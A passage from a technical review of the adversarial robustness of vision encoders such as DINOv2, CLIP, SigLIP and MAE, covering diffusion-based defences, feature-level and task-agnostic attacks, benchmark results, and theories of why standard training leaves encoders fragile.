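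The attacker knew about the cleaning step and the strength of the noise, and the attacks used gradients through the whole system. The researchers ran the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised models. The attacker didn't know the particular noise the system would draw, which is realistic for a system that draws new noise each time.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the exact noise, using PGD at 2/255. The defended model was much less accurate against this attacker, and adding more noise barely helped, but it was still more accurate than the undefended model. They concluded that some of the protection comes from the cleaning, which removes part of the perturbation, and the rest comes from the noise being unpredictable.

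Masked models don't offer a comparable defence. Filling in three quarters of an image loses a lot of detail, and the visible patches still contain the attacker's changes. Neither training masked models to reconstruct every patch nor fine-tuning the classifier on the reconstructions made them perform as well as the models trained on noise.

### Objective, noise or inference procedure?

Generative training and Bayes' rule are not enough to make a classifier robust. SBGC, an earlier method, also classifies by likelihood with a model related to diffusion models, but it calculates the likelihood by integration instead of averaging prediction errors over noise. When Chen and colleagues attacked it at 8/255, its accuracy fell from 95.04% to 0.00%. The two classifiers may differ in other ways, but the result suggests the averaging matters for robustness.

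Adding noise at test time isn't enough to make a classifier robust either. Chen and colleagues trained a version of their network on noisy images with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, instead of the noise-prediction loss. It reached 82.48% clean accuracy but had no robustness. They suggest that a network has to learn features that survive noise if it is trained to remove it, but not if it is trained only to classify.

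The certificates help explain how generative training and classification by likelihood combine. The proof for the plain diffusion classifier relies on the network's outputs being bounded and averaged over Gaussian noise, which limits how fast the class probabilities can change, however the network was trained. Training determines how much more probability the correct label gets than the others, and therefore how large a change to the input the classifier can withstand.

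RDC's cleaning stage depends much more on randomness. The standard version picks one noise level at random at each of its five steps. Another version averages over all the levels, which gives the same direction on average but with less randomness. An ordinary classifier kept 71.68% accuracy under attack with the random version in front of it and 2.34% with the averaged version. Chen and colleagues argue that the randomness smooths out weak spots in the classifier, but given what happened to DiffPure, some of the difference could come from the attack not handling the randomness properly.

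Training a model to remove noise seems to improve robustness in a way that other objectives do not. Huang, Chen and Lin adversarially trained a base-size transformer on ImageNet while also training it to match a diffusion model's features. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 48.06% to 50.24%. When they used features from MAE, CLIP or DINOv3 (a successor to DINOv2) in a similar setup, training collapsed. On CIFAR-10, matching a network trained to classify noisy images lowered robustness.

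Most of the robustness in these systems therefore comes from the inference procedure, which adds noise and then averages over it or removes it. Training on noisy images makes that procedure accurate enough to be useful. The encoder alone, with an ordinary classifier attached, has at most a small advantage at small perturbation budgets, and it had no advantage in the one controlled test at 4/255.

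## Attacks on frozen features and their effect across tasks

An attack on a classifier tests the encoder and the layers on top of it together. In Parmar's tests, removing one of those layers, a batch-normalisation layer, almost doubled MoCo v3's accuracy under PGD. A feature attack leaves these layers out and finds the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, the distance that the frozen encoder's features move. The gradients run only through the encoder, so an overconfident classifier can't mask them.

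How far an attack moves an encoder's features limits its effect on a linear classifier but doesn't determine it. Suppose the correct class beats a rival by a margin m, and w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If the attack moves the features by Δ, the new margin is m + w·Δ, so the rival can win only if the features move at least m/‖w‖. An encoder whose features never moved that far within the attack budget would protect any linear classifier with at least this value of m/‖w‖ for every rival, whatever the task.

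A large Δ doesn't guarantee that the classifier fails, because Δ must also point against w. An attacker who knows the classifier can aim for that direction, so a feature attack usually overstates robust accuracy by more than an attack on the task would.

One altered image can cause errors in several tasks because they all use the same features. A vision transformer outputs one vector for the whole image, called the class token, and one vector per patch. Classifiers often use the class token, while segmentation and depth estimation rely mainly on the patch vectors.

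### Comparing feature attacks with attacks on one task

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues attacked a photograph of a horse in three ways. An attack on a DINOv2 classifier changed its prediction to "cow". An attack on segmentation damaged the segmentation outlines, but the classifier still predicted "horse". An attack on the features damaged the outlines and changed the prediction to "cat".

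Their attack minimises the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean features,

cos( f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ ),

where μ is the average feature vector over a set of training images. Without this subtraction, the similarity can be misleading, because some encoders' features aren't centred on zero. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vectors, so it is easier to compare between encoders than a raw distance.

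The attack ran for 50 steps and could change no pixel value by more than 8/255. The researchers also fixed the overall distortion at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, or a typical change of about 2.5/255, so the attack is closer to one with a budget of 2.5/255 than 8/255. They saved the attacked images as ordinary 8-bit files before testing them, so the results include the effect of rounding.

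The table shows results for two DINOv2 encoders on Pascal VOC photographs. Classification is measured by accuracy in per cent, and segmentation by region overlap on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Target of the attack | Small, classification | Small, segmentation | Base, classification | Base, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
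| Patch vectors | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Both kinds of feature | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Classification | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

Attacking the patch vectors did almost as much damage to each task as attacking that task directly. For the base encoder, it damaged segmentation slightly more than the segmentation attack did. A well-optimised segmentation attack should do at least as much damage as one that ignores the task, so this segmentation attack was not the worst case.

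Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks on one task have a limited effect on others, but their results support this only for the segmentation attack, which left classification accuracy above 40%. The classification attack cut the segmentation score from about 81 to between 14 and 20.

The feature attack also worked on other tasks and encoders. In image search with the large DINOv2 encoder, it reduced mean average precision on the easiest queries from 87.9 to 1.0. It reduced CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, from 55.95% to 0.03%.

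#### Attacking a fine-tuned copy

Many developers fine-tune a public encoder and keep the result private. Pulfer and colleagues made perturbations with the public weights and tested them on fine-tuned copies, using photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent under the feature attack. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

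| Encoder | Not fine-tuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

MSN trains a student that sees a partly hidden view of an image to match a teacher that sees another view. LoRA gave little protection to any of the three encoders. Full fine-tuning made most of the perturbations fail, but it protects a product only while the fine-tuned weights stay secret.

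### Classification, segmentation and depth under larger attacks

In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) attacked DINO and DINOv2 with perturbations of up to 8/255, using 20 steps from a random starting point. They trained one linear layer per task on each frozen encoder. Their feature attack maximised the plain distance between the features of the clean and perturbed images, using the class token for classification and the patch vectors for the other tasks.

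The table shows their results for the two base-size encoders. The CIFAR and STL-10 rows give accuracy in per cent, and the next three rows give segmentation overlap from 0 to 100. The last row gives the typical error in estimated distance, in metres, so higher is worse.

| Dataset | DINOv2, clean | DINOv2, feature attack | DINOv2, task attack | DINO, clean | DINO, feature attack | DINO, task attack |
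|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 4 | 0 | 94 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| STL-10 | 99 | 20 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| ADE20K | 45 | 0 | 1 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| Cityscapes | 68 | 3 | 0 | 45 | 6 | 6 |
| Pascal VOC | 83 | 0 | 1 | 56 | 6 | 0 |
| NYU Depth | 0.46 | 1.29 | 2.74 | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |

Results on STL-10 show that testing with a feature attack can overestimate an encoder's robustness. The attack on the classifier reduced both DINO and DINOv2 to zero accuracy, whereas DINOv2 kept 20% under the feature attack, a small advantage over DINO.

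Segmentation performance collapsed under both attacks, as it did for the ResNet-50 encoders of Çağatan and colleagues. In depth estimation, the feature attack caused much less damage than the depth attack. A likely reason is that the error in a depth estimate can keep growing, while a pixel's class is either right or wrong. Scrambled features give a poor depth estimate, but an attacker who knows the depth layer can push the estimate much further from the truth.

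Even Kowalczuk and colleagues' depth attack probably fell short of the worst case. It raised the error to 2.60 metres on the small DINOv2 encoder with a budget of 8/255. On the same dataset and with the same size of encoder, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026, *Dithering Defense*) raised the error from 0.55 to 6.41 metres with a budget of only 3/255. A larger budget should do at least as much damage, so the difference in error must come from the attack or the depth layer. Belousov and colleagues ran 50 steps instead of 20 and maximised the error itself instead of a training loss.

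#### Does it help to attack attention as well?

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, added a second target, the attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. Their attack is designed to minimize the overlap between the last layer's weights for the perturbed image and those for the clean image. Like a plain feature attack, it needs no labels or knowledge of the task.

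The plain feature attack was enough for classification. At 2/255 it succeeded on 96.5% to 98.1% of images, depending on the vision transformer, compared with at least 99.8% for PGD with labels. Attacking attention made more difference on detailed tasks. At 8/255, attacking the captioning model BLIP-2 through its CLIP encoder lowered its CIDEr score from 129.1 to 19.4 with the feature attack and to 7.9 with the attention attack. For depth estimation with the base DINOv2 encoder, the error was 1.07 metres under the feature attack and 1.35 metres under the attention attack.

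Silva and colleagues suggest that captioning, segmentation and depth estimation depend on relations between parts of the image, which attention carries. This is plausible, but the choice of features may explain some of the difference. Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked only the patch vectors and reached 1.29 metres on depth estimation with the same encoder size and budget.

### DINOv2 and SigLIP at 3/255

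Belousov and colleagues designed a defence, and their results without it are a useful baseline at a budget slightly below the usual 4/255. Under PGD, the small DINOv2 encoder's classification accuracy on Pascal VOC fell from 94.89% to 0.00%, and its segmentation overlap fell from 79.26 to 10.50. On easy image searches, its mean average precision fell from 84.46 to 0.46, and the base and large encoders started a few points higher but fell to the same score.

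They also attacked PaliGemma, a vision-language model that uses a SigLIP encoder, by targeting only SigLIP's features. The table compares the percentage of VQAv2 questions answered correctly under this attack and under an earlier attack by Pulfer and colleagues on the same kind of model. The SIA attack averages gradients over copies of the image whose blocks have been resized, flipped, rotated or otherwise changed.

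| Type of question | Clean | PGD at 40 decibels (earlier study) | PGD at 3/255 (2026 study) | SIA at 3/255 (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 95.9 | 76.0 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| Number | 72.7 | 38.7 | 50.3 | 32.4 |
| Other | 77.1 | 41.6 | 51.8 | 32.7 |

A budget of 3/255 gives roughly 40 decibels, so the two PGD attacks are about the same size. Their results still differ by 6 to 12 points, perhaps partly because the formula in the 2026 study does not subtract the average features.

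These scores don't show that SigLIP is more robust than DINOv2, even though they are much better. A feature attack doesn't specifically target the features the language model needs, and SIA lowered the scores considerably without a larger budget. When Malik and colleagues attacked the whole of LLaVA instead of only its encoder, accuracy on VQAv2 fell to 0%, though the budget was 8/255 and the encoder was CLIP. Nobody seems to have run such an attack on PaliGemma.

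Combining DINOv2 and SigLIP doesn't protect against attacks either. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, a 2026 study of robot control, cites a result for OpenVLA, which uses features from both encoders. PGD with a budget of 16/255 reduced its success rate in simulated tasks from more than 95% to less than 5%. The result doesn't show how the combination would perform at 4/255.

#### Why fragile perturbations are not a defence

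Simple changes to an attacked image can undo an attack that wasn't designed to withstand them. Flipping attacked images horizontally raised DINOv2's retrieval score from 0.46 to 82.02, almost its clean level. But the score was only 4.02 after flipping images attacked with SIA, which is designed to withstand such changes.

Belousov and colleagues propose dithering as a defence, which reduces each colour channel to a few brightness levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. With three levels and some blur, DINOv2 kept 79.55% classification accuracy under SIA, and 77.33% when the attacker knew about the dithering.

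The second figure is probably too high. Dithering has no useful gradient, so the attacker had to approximate one, as BPDA does. Using this approximation at every step weakened the attack so much that even the undefended encoder kept 91.61% accuracy, compared with 0.39% under ordinary SIA. The researchers therefore also tried using it in half the steps, which gave the 77.33%. Because the approximation can weaken the attack even when there is no defence, this figure is a poor basis for judging the defence.

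### Are image detectors built on DINOv2 harder to fool?

Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) report a large advantage for DINOv2 in *Backbone is All You Need*. They attacked detectors that distinguish real photographs from the output of image generators. Each detector was a small classifier on a frozen CLIP, Swin or DINOv2 encoder. The attacks took 14 steps at a budget of 8/255. The table shows how often, in per cent, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

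| What the attack uses | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole detector (white-box PGD) | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Encoder and a substitute classifier guided by text | 100 | 99 | 56 |
| Encoder and one substitute linear layer | 83 | 84 | 49 |
| Encoder features only | 50 | 51 | 28 |

The second row shows the researchers' own attack. It trains a substitute classifier to place real images near CLIP's text features for "this image is real" and generated images near those for "this image is fake". The attack then pushes each image away from its own description and towards the other one. This works about as well as attacking with knowledge of the detector, at least for CLIP and Swin.

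The plain feature attack did much worse, probably because the detectors have only two output classes. Scrambling a photograph's features will usually push it out of the right class when there are 1,000 classes, but may well leave it there when there are only two. The attacker needs to know which direction leads to the wrong class, and the substitute classifier provides this.

#### Testing the explanation

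Musso and colleagues attribute DINOv2's result to its training on both whole images and patches, which they think produces stable features. They also mention register tokens, extra vectors that keep a few patches from developing extreme values. They suggest that both make the loss smoother and remove the sharp gradients that PGD exploits.

They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit well with the other evidence. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so it doesn't need steep gradients. If DINOv2's features were stable in general, its classification accuracy wouldn't fall to zero at 3/255, and image search wouldn't fail under an attack on the features alone. Comparing DINOv2 encoders with and without register tokens would test that part of the explanation directly.

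A weak attack is a more likely cause. The study does not report longer runs, repeated random starts or AutoAttack, and 14 steps is few for an encoder on which the attack works poorly. In Parmar's linear-probe tests, PGD missed many more adversarial examples for DINOv2-Giant than for MoCo v3, so it may be a particularly unreliable measure of this family's robustness. An attacker could change at least 62% of the detector's answers.

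Some of the difference could still be real. Telling real photographs from generated ones may depend on different features than telling horses from cows, and DINOv2 might keep those features more stable. Running the same white-box attack for several hundred steps with several random starts, and then running AutoAttack, would take little effort and largely settle whether the difference is real.

Perturbations that Musso and colleagues made for the other encoders also rarely worked on DINOv2, succeeding 8% to 10% of the time. But perturbations often fail to transfer between very different encoders, so this isn't evidence that DINOv2 is robust to white-box attacks.

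A much smaller experiment suggests the opposite. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) measured how far the patch features of five encoders moved between 15 clean images and their adversarial versions. DINOv2's features moved most, by an average cosine distance of 0.13 to 0.18, while those of a CLIP encoder with large patches moved by about 0.05. Fifteen images are too few to rank encoders, and the researchers attribute CLIP's small shift to its coarse patch grid.

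### DINOv3

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, has become popular for detecting manipulated images, but most tests of its robustness don't involve an attacker. In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), the score of a DINOv3 model that locates edited regions fell only from 0.907 to 0.892 under heavy random noise. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) found a DINOv3 detector more robust than its competitors to compression, shrinking, noise and blur. The study suggests that DINOv3 learned this tolerance from the distorted views in its pretraining.

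High accuracy on blurred or compressed images doesn't show that a model can withstand an attack. With the small DINOv2 encoder, Pulfer and colleagues measured 96.3% classification accuracy on clean images, 94.5% after blurring and 95.8% after strong JPEG compression. An attack on the classifier reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

The only public white-box test of DINOv3 appears to be *DINOmite*, a small project by berlickihubert that used FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. It shows examples of the attacked images, which can't establish how often the attacks succeed or how large a perturbation makes DINOv3 fail. DINOv3 may well be as fragile as DINOv2, since both are trained to match features across distorted views of an image, but this hasn't been measured.

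### Do feature attacks rank the objectives?

The widest comparison can't answer this, although its 18 encoders cover seven training methods and range from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Besides DINO, DINOv2, MAE, MSN and I-JEPA, it includes iBOT, which adds masked prediction to DINO's self-distillation, and CAE, which predicts representations of hidden patches. But for the full set, Pulfer and colleagues report a relative measure,

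η = 100 × (performance lost to the feature attack) / (performance lost to the task attack).

An encoder that loses all its performance under both attacks scores 100, and so does one that loses the same small amount under both. The measure shows that feature attacks work almost as well as task attacks, but not which encoder is harder to fool.

Before fine-tuning, the accuracy ranking of three of the encoders depends on the attack. Under the feature attack, MSN kept 9.9% accuracy, MAE 6.2% and DINOv2 0.2%. Under the classification attack, MAE kept 5.9%, MSN 5.1% and DINOv2 4.4%. DINOv2 came last both times, but the classification attack left it with about 4 points more accuracy than the feature attack did, even though the classification attack had more information. The classification attack therefore isn't precise enough to rank encoders 1.5 points apart.

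*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) presents an attack that tries to push images towards a chosen target without knowing the downstream task. It left ten encoders with the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, 10.21%, which is about what guessing would give. They included BYOL, SimCLR, MoCo v3 and SwAV, as well as SupCon, which is contrastive but uses labels.

Results for model size also conflict. The largest DINOv2 encoder scored 7.4 on retrieval under the feature attack, while the three smaller ones scored 0.6 to 1.6. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found the smallest of three DINOv2 encoders most robust to 8/255 attacks when spotting defective products. The base and large encoders scored 6 to 13 points lower at telling defective images from normal ones. All three had a defence, and small DINOv2 encoders also tend to do best at this kind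 of task without an attack.

Most of these budgets are too large to distinguish the encoders. At 3/255 and above, nearly every score is close to zero, and the few points that remain depend on the attack. Feature attacks at 0.1/255 to 1/255 would be more informative, particularly if researchers divided how far the features move by the typical distance between the features of two unrelated images. Bhosikar and colleagues measured this ratio for LeWorldModel. Measuring it for DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and a supervised encoder of equal size would compare the encoders without a classifier.

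## Why standard objectives leave encoders exposed

Encoders trained to predict labels, match captions or fill in hidden patches nearly all drop to almost zero accuracy under attacks with budgets of 4/255 or less, even though these objectives have little in common. Some of the proposed explanations rest on proofs, mostly about untrained networks or synthetic data, while others are conjectures supported by experiments.

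### How small slopes add up

Suppose the right class beats a rival by a margin m, and let gᵢ be the slope of that margin with respect to pixel value i. A small perturbation δ changes the margin by about Σ gᵢδᵢ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving every value by exactly ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The margin then falls by

ε Σ |gᵢ|.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument for linear models, where it is exact. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, the drop in the margin at ε = 4/255 is about 2,361 times the average size of its slopes. An average size of about 0.0021 is enough to erase a margin of 5, which is 99.3% confidence in a two-class problem. Changing one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum would then move the margin by only 0.0021 on average.

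Random noise does much less damage because its effects mostly cancel. If all the slopes are the same size and each value moves up or down by 4/255 at random, the margin typically changes by about 0.013 instead of 5.

Real networks are not linear. FGSM takes this single step and PGD takes several, so comparing them shows how far the linear approximation holds. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) reports results for both attacks on released ImageNet models. At 0.25/255, DINO's base transformer had 58.4% accuracy under FGSM and 58.0% under PGD, so the linear step caused almost all of the lost accuracy. At 1/255, the same model had 22.2% under FGSM and 14.1% under PGD, while a supervised ResNet-50 had 11.5% and 0.7%. The sum of slopes explains why tiny changes can be enough to fool a network, but it underestimates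 what an attacker can do with larger changes.

### What the training losses leave out

None of the standard losses contains this sum, because they depend only on the network's outputs for the training images. Two networks with identical outputs on every training image have the same loss, but their slopes could be very different. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and image distortions limit the slopes indirectly, but neither targets the combination that an attacker uses.

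Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derived what the missing term would look like. Suppose half of the training loss comes from clean images and half from the same images after an FGSM attack. For small ε, this amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty of

(ε/2) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|.

Without such a penalty, networks start training with large slopes. Standard initialisation gives a neuron with n inputs random weights of about 1/√n in size, which keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer. If one neuron received all n pixel values, an attacker who could change each by up to ε could shift its output by about ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples n and so doubles the shift.

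Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √n growth holds at initialisation for a wide class of fully connected and convolutional networks. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training but weakened with stronger regularisation. They also found that the last few points of test accuracy came with considerably larger gradients.

The proof concerns random weights, so it doesn't show that a trained encoder has to be fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough network can represent a function that resists small perturbations. Standard training doesn't specifically favor such a function.

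### Predictive but fragile features

Training might also keep large slopes because they are useful. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain patterns that predict the class but can be reversed by a small perturbation. For two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each image. A fragile feature is useful but not robust.

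Their main experiment trained a network on almost nothing but fragile features:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and perturb it slightly so that a standard classifier predicts "cat".
2. Label the altered image "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
3. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, with the target classes chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. A harder version used a fixed target for each class, so that all dogs, for example, were relabeled as cats. The visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones.

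Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. The perturbations must therefore have carried information about the target class that also holds for ordinary images. This is strong evidence that supervised networks use fragile features, though Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes.

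In a toy problem with two Gaussian clusters, vulnerability provably comes from a mismatch between the distances that matter for telling the classes apart and the distance that limits the attacker. The theorem makes the idea precise, but it may not apply to photographs, which are not Gaussian clusters.

### Do other objectives learn the same fragile features?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that a truly useful feature should help under any training objective. They built training sets in which only a supervised network's fragile features matched the labels. They then trained SimCLR, MAE and a diffusion model on the images and fitted a linear probe to each.

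On CIFAR-10, SimCLR trained on fragile features reached only 43% of the accuracy it had after training on natural images, and the worst-performing objective reached 31%. When the training set was built from an adversarially trained network's features instead, every objective reached at least 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

However, the set-up makes poor transfer likely for another reason. Each image still showed its original object, and only a faint pattern matched the label. Training on the labels pushes a supervised network to learn that pattern. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't use the labels, and a network can lower its loss by representing the visible object. It might therefore fail to learn the pattern even if the pattern were informative.

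Self-supervised encoders can have fragile features of their own, so the result also doesn't imply that they are robust. Li and colleagues looked for such features by altering random noise until a self-supervised network treated it like a natural image. They then trained new networks on the altered noise. The table shows the new networks' percentage accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Source of the fragile features | New supervised network | New SimCLR network | New MAE network | New diffusion model |
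|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 18.7 | 60.0 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| MAE | 12.0 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 15.5 |
| Diffusion | 14.1 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 31.1 |

SimCLR learned a great deal from patterns that looked like noise and were nearly useless to MAE. The effect was weaker for the diffusion model, and MAE's features helped SimCLR almost as much as they helped MAE. Still, changing the objective seems to change which fragile features a network learns, without removing them. This fits Rando and colleagues' finding that perturbations made for one DINO transformer worked better on another DINO transformer than on a supervised one.

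An attack aimed at the wrong objective can make a network look more robust than it is. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 78.5% clean accuracy, Li and colleagues' attack on the contrastive loss reduced accuracy only to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%.

### Shared features or flaws in one network?

Standard training leaves models vulnerable even when the training set is built from robust features. When Li and colleagues trained on such a set, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 0.2% for SimCLR and 3.5% for a supervised network. They infer that some of the vulnerability comes from the models, not just the data.

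Crawford and colleagues tested this by separating attacks that use fragile features from attacks that exploit a flaw in one particular network. For each CIFAR-10 classifier they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starting weights. If a perturbation also substantially changes the copies' outputs, it probably uses a feature of the data that all five networks learned. If it barely changes them, it probably exploits a flaw in the attacked network.

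Most successful attacks at 8/255 on the networks trained on robust features still used shared features. These networks had 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Standard training had apparently found new fragile features in images that were supposed to contain none, so flaws in the individual networks weren't the main problem.

For an ordinary ResNet-50, 64% of successful attacks at a perturbation budget of 1/255 changed the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. That share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

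If the same pattern holds for pretrained encoders, some of the differences between them at perturbations of 1/255 and below may be due more to chance in a single training run than to the pretraining objective.

Crawford and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. It raised accuracy against perturbations of 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but accuracy at 8/255 stayed below 1%. The average perturbation needed to alter the shared features stayed at about 3.3/255, compared with 13/255 in an adversarially trained network. A change to standard training can therefore remove many flaws while leaving the fragile features in place.

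### Does contrastive training spread images too evenly?

Gupta and colleagues argue that contrastive self-supervision makes encoders fragile because of where it places images in feature space. The features have length one, so they lie on a sphere. SimCLR pushes each image away from every other image in its batch, although on CIFAR-10 about a tenth of them share its class.

The argument builds on *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020), which describes the resulting arrangement. Views of the same image lie close together (alignment), and different images spread out evenly over the sphere (uniformity). The paper proves that the loss splits into one term for each property as the number of negative examples grows without limit.

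Spreading representations evenly leaves classes poorly separated. In Gupta and colleagues' self-supervised CIFAR-10 network, images of different classes were on average 1.19 times as far apart as images of the same class. The ratio was 1.98 in a supervised contrastive network, which pulls images of the same class together. The researchers infer that images in the self-supervised network lie closer to class boundaries and are easier to push across them.

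They call this last step intuitive and don't prove it. To first order, the perturbation size an attacker needs is the margin divided by the sum of the slopes, and the spacing of the features mainly affects the margin. An encoder with narrow margins could still be robust if its features barely moved when pixels changed.

The controlled experiments partly support the argument. Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for 1,000 epochs with similar distortions and averaged five runs. The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255.

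| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 18.6 | 13.6 |
| Supervised, contrastive | 24.3 | 11.9 |
| Self-supervised, contrastive | 13.7 | 8.7 |

Self-supervised contrastive training produced the least robust encoders on both datasets. The better of the two supervised methods depended on the dataset, so pulling examples of the same class together doesn't always beat ordinary cross-entropy.

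Pushing apart images of the same class probably makes SimCLR more fragile at small perturbation budgets. The best evidence is an experiment in which SimCLR was changed to stop pushing apart images whose features were already very similar, since these probably belong to the same class. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, about halfway to that of the supervised contrastive network. At 8/255, though, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both ordinary supervised and self-supervised networks to 0.0%.

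The argument is weaker as a general account of how contrastive methods differ from others. Among the ResNets that Çağatan and colleagues tested, the contrastive MoCo v3 was more robust than DINO, which uses no negative examples. They also found no meaningful correlation between robustness and the distances within and between classes in CIFAR-10 features. With only eight encoders, they could have missed a moderate correlation, but the result counts against the step that Gupta and colleagues left unproved.

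### Must an accurate classifier be fragile?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that accuracy and robustness conflict for one kind of synthetic data. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each normally distributed around a mean shifted slightly towards the label.

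Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a shift of 0.03. Each alone is right about 51% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can change the shift from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature withstands the attack but is right at most 95% of the time.

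Write p for the strong feature's accuracy. The theorem is that any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has at most

δ p / (1 − p)

accuracy under this attack. For p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy keeps at most 19%. More data can't help, because the most accurate classifier has to use the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, with slightly stronger weak features, standard training of a linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives 95% for both.

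It is an open question whether classifiers of photographs must also trade accuracy for robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar toy problem in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but training with standard losses still produces a fragile one. In that case, the fragility comes from the training objective.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into ordinary error and boundary error, which is the share of images that the model gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach of a decision boundary. When You and colleagues attacked an undefended MAE classifier at 4/255, the ordinary error was 17% and the boundary error 83%. Higher clean accuracy isn't enough, because correcting some of the ordinary errors would only turn them into boundary errors unless those images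 also ended up further from a boundary.

The trade-off doesn't explain the ranking of encoders with standard training. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, for example, MoCo v3 beat the supervised transformer both with and without an attack.

### What learning from distorted images does and doesn't buy

DINO and SimCLR train encoders to give similar features to different crops and colourings of an image, but this doesn't cover most of the changes an attacker can make. A crop or colour change has only a few adjustable settings, such as position, size and hue, while an attacker can adjust all 150,528 values in a 224×224 RGB image.

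Training on random noise of the same size as the attack gives a network little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on networks that read handwritten digits. Under FGSM, a network trained without noise had an error rate of 89.4%, while similar networks trained with two kinds of noise had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. One trained on attacked images had an error rate of 17.9%. Random noise rarely changes an image in a direction that causes errors, so the network gets little practice at resisting such changes.

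Crawford and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations survive the flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that a network saw in training. After an ordinary PGD attack at 16/255, 95.1% of the distorted images kept the attacker's chosen label. When they instead designed perturbations that would not affect the four distorted copies, distortion returned 85.7% of the images to their correct class. A network that is insensitive to these distortions on clean images is evidently also insensitive to them when an image contains another class's fragile features.

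By this test, the perturbations that Belousov and colleagues undid by flipping DINOv2's input images look more like flaws than shared features. This is only a guess, because their attack had no target class and a much smaller budget.

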